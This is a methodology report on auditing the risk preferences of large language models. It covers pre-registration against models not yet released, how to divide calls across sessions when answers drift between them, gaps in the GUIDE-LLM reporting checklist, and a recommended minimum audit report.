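Pre-registration works best when the data don't exist yet. A researcher studying a released model can run the whole experiment, register it the next day and run it again. Timestamps in the archive prove that the published answers came after the registration, but not that the researcher hadn't already seen the same result.

Thomas and colleagues avoid this by using a model that is not yet available outside its developer when the study is registered. The researcher finalizes the procedure on current models, registers it along with the rules for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

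The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model judged whether reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were written by AI. In the other, it compared the calories in two days of food diaries, where the second day was lower about half the time. They tried 11 configurations on models from four providers and looked for those that produced a false finding. The false finding disappeared on the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. They then registered the experiment itself. Six of the seven configurations that had produced a false finding on the previous model did not produce one on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying release.

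The 72.7% figure for the diary task partly reflects a low threshold. A configuration counted as producing a false finding if the model named the second day in at least 53% of valid answers, and the sample had 100 pairs. A model that guessed would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such findings would disappear on the next model even if the configurations had no influence. The protocol would still have blocked those findings, but the figure is weak evidence that a configuration's real effect on one model fails to carry over to the next.

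The protocol suits claims about models in general. For example, Mikaelson and colleagues could register the prediction that OpenAI's next full-size model will have a certainty equivalent between 9.5 and 10.5, and test it on the day of release. The protocol can't be used for a claim about a particular model that is already available, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Economists already register experiments with people, but their forms don't fit model audits well. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Gai, 2026), an entry in the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials, is part of the same project as the tests by Wang and colleagues. The public part of the entry describes an experiment with 500 human participants, who face the same changes in dialogue and answer format as the models did. It gives no plan for the model runs, which the team had reported a year earlier.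 The entry has fields for the randomization method and ethics approval but none for a model version, so an auditor would have to describe the snapshot and its shutdown date in the free text.

Vaccaro wants journals, conferences and funders to make pre-registration standard for these experiments. A journal rule requiring authors to deposit data and code would make reanalysis possible if the data included the raw replies, but it wouldn't reveal discarded prompts.

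### One long session or many short ones?

The number of calls is only part of a sampling plan. If a model's answers shift between sessions, 1,000 calls on one afternoon measure that afternoon very precisely and say little about the following week. For S sessions of n calls each, the squared standard error of a choice share is

SE² = s²/S + p(1 − p)/(S × n)

Here p is the average share and s is the standard deviation of the true share across sessions. Making more calls in each session reduces only the second term, so reducing the first requires more sessions.

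GPT-4o's share of Yes answers to the trolley question was 41.5%, 30.3% and 14% on three occasions. The standard deviation of these shares is 13.8 percentage points, or 13.6 after subtracting sampling error. The table shows what different divisions of 1,000 calls would achieve with a share near 30%. It also includes a much smaller standard deviation (s) of 2 points for comparison.

| Sessions × calls | Standard error if s is 13.8 points | Standard error if s is 2 points |
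|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 13.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 2 × 500 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 × 200 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 × 100 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 20 × 50 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

The usual formula ignores s and gives 1.4 points for every row. An auditor who used it after making all the calls in one session would understate the error by a factor of nearly ten with the larger s.

Three values from two teams can only illustrate the point. If the true shares follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for s runs from about 7 to 87 points, although s cannot exceed 50 for a percentage. The value also depends on the question, since Tschisgale and Wulff found hardly any variation beyond sampling error when they repeated a physics question to the same snapshot. None of the known reruns provides a published value of s for a gamble, so each audit has to estimate its own.

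The estimate needs no extra calls. Suppose ten sessions of 100 calls average 30%, and the ten shares have a standard deviation of 8 points. Sampling alone would give a variance of 21 (in squared points), but the observed variance is 64. That leaves 43 for real differences between sessions, so s is about 6.6 points. The standard error of the average is 8/√10, or 2.5 points. With ten sessions, the 95% margin is 2.26 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, or 5.7 points.

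Starting a session also takes some effort. If that effort is worth as much as c calls, the most efficient session length is

n = √(c × p(1 − p)) / s

With c = 100 and a share of 30%, this gives about 33 calls per session if s is 13.8 points and about 230 if s is 2 points. An auditor who doesn't know s should favour more sessions, because a scheduled script makes them easy to run.

The same reasoning applies to the certainty equivalent. Suppose it varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.3 tokens, and the sampling error with 50 answers per sure amount is 0.1 tokens. Collecting all 550 answers in one session gives a standard error of 0.32 tokens. Spreading them over ten sessions, with five answers per amount in each, reduces it to 0.14.

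The formula treats sessions as independent draws, so ten sessions in one day would not achieve this if server changes last for weeks. The auditor should spread the sessions over as long a period as practical. If the model changes permanently halfway through, the overall average describes neither version, so the example plan reports the two periods separately.

### The GUIDE-LLM checklist

The broadest agreement on what to report is GUIDE-LLM, a checklist that Feuerriegel and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* (online in June 2026 and in the July issue). It covers behavioural studies that use a model as a research tool or study the model itself.

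A core team drafted 29 items. In the first round of a Delphi process, a method for finding agreement among experts through repeated surveys, 68 researchers rated each item from "strongly exclude" to "strongly include". The team merged and revised the items, which left 22. In the second round, 80 researchers voted to include or exclude each one. The team kept the 14 items that received more than two thirds of the votes, a threshold it had registered beforehand.

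Most of the 14 items help with reproducibility. They include the exact model version and date of access, which all 80 experts supported, and the exact prompts, which 79 supported. Others cover the settings and number of runs, the system-wide instructions, whether the model remembered earlier sessions, any processing of the answers, and the code for the calls. The item on human validation fits preference audits less well because a gamble has no correct answer, but a person can still check that the parser read the replies correctly.

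Conversation transcripts received 53 votes, one fewer than required for inclusion. For a preference audit this is the most serious omission, because once a model is retired, nobody can recompute its results without its saved replies. Experts told the team informally that they had voted against some useful items because those didn't apply to enough kinds of study. The online version lists transcripts as optional, along with comparisons between models and the risk that a model had seen the test in training.

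The checklist also has no item for repeated sessions, the share of refusals, an approaching shutdown date or checks for a changed system. An auditor could answer all 14 items after one afternoon of calls. Himmelreich could have completed it with his March 5 results alone, and readers would have had no sign that the share of Yes answers would halve nine days later.

Pre-registration isn't among the items either. Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that researchers could tune prompts and settings to get a result, and that preventing this may require pre-registration. They wanted a short minimum list for many kinds of research, so these gaps are a reason to extend it for audits rather than discard it.

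### Standardize the test or vary it?

Wang and colleagues draw seven recommendations from their tests and from practice in experiments with people:

1. Use the default temperature and fix the random seed.
2. Avoid personas unless the research question requires them.
3. Describe payments as one would to human participants.
4. Add examples and comprehension questions, especially for complex tasks.
5. Ask a series of questions in one continuing conversation.
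6. Let the model name its answer freely where possible.
7. Report the share of invalid answers.

The last one belongs in every audit. Several of the others help compare models with people, but can interfere when the goal is to study the model itself. For example, in a continuing conversation, earlier gambles can influence later ones.

Default temperatures also differ, from 0.3 for DeepSeek to 1 for GPT-4o in these tests, so DeepSeek would look more decisive even if the two models had the same scores. The researchers found no effect of temperature, but they measured consistency in the budget tasks, not the steepness of choice shares. Repeated calls also need a different seed each time, because a fixed seed would defeat the purpose of repeating them.

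Based on his rerun of the trolley study, Himmelreich recommends that researchers pre-register their methods (he notes that he did not), use several prompts, collect data at several times, report OpenAI's system fingerprint, analyse refusals instead of excluding them, and distinguish safety behaviour from moral reasoning. For an audit, the last point means that a model's refusal to gamble with someone's savings isn't evidence of risk aversion. The advice on fingerprints is less useful now because OpenAI has deprecated the field.

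Wang and colleagues want researchers to settle on common procedures so that studies are comparable, while Himmelreich wants each study to vary its prompts. Their own results support him. If the answer format alone changes about half of the decisions, a standard format makes studies agree without showing that any of them measured a stable preference. An audit can do both by including one standard prompt for comparison with earlier work and several others to show how much the result depends on the prompt.

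### A minimum report for a preference audit

The list below combines these recommendations with the requirements from earlier sections. Items marked "Inferred" follow from the problems described in this report, and none of the four sources includes them in this form.

| What to report | Basis |
|---|---|
| Exact snapshot, endpoint and settings | Feuerriegel and colleagues, Vaccaro |
| Full prompts, system message and whether calls share a conversation | Feuerriegel and colleagues |
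| Registered plan, departures from it and all pilot versions | Vaccaro; Himmelreich for registration |
| Results for each wording and option order | Himmelreich for several prompts; full breakdown inferred |
| Date and result of each session | Himmelreich for several sessions; separate results inferred |
| Standard error that includes variation between sessions | Inferred |
| Share of refusals and other invalid answers | Wang and colleagues, Himmelreich |
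| Estimates with refusals counted each way | Inferred |
| Number of sure choices at every amount, including the tie | Inferred |
| Code for making calls and reading answers | Feuerriegel and colleagues |
| Every raw reply | Optional for Feuerriegel and colleagues; as a requirement, inferred |
| Results of the change-detection prompts | Inferred |
| Announced shutdown date, or a statement that there is none | Inferred |
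| Funding and free access to models | Feuerriegel and colleagues |

Most of this can go in an appendix or the archive. The abstract needs only enough detail to stop readers from taking one number as a fixed property of the model. The abstract for the invented GPT-4.1 audit might read: "Over ten sessions between 7 December 2026 and 7 January 2027, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 had an average certainty equivalent of 7.6 tokens (95% interval 7.2 to 8.0). Results for the eight prompt forms ranged from 6.9 to 8.3, and the model refused 0.4% of calls."
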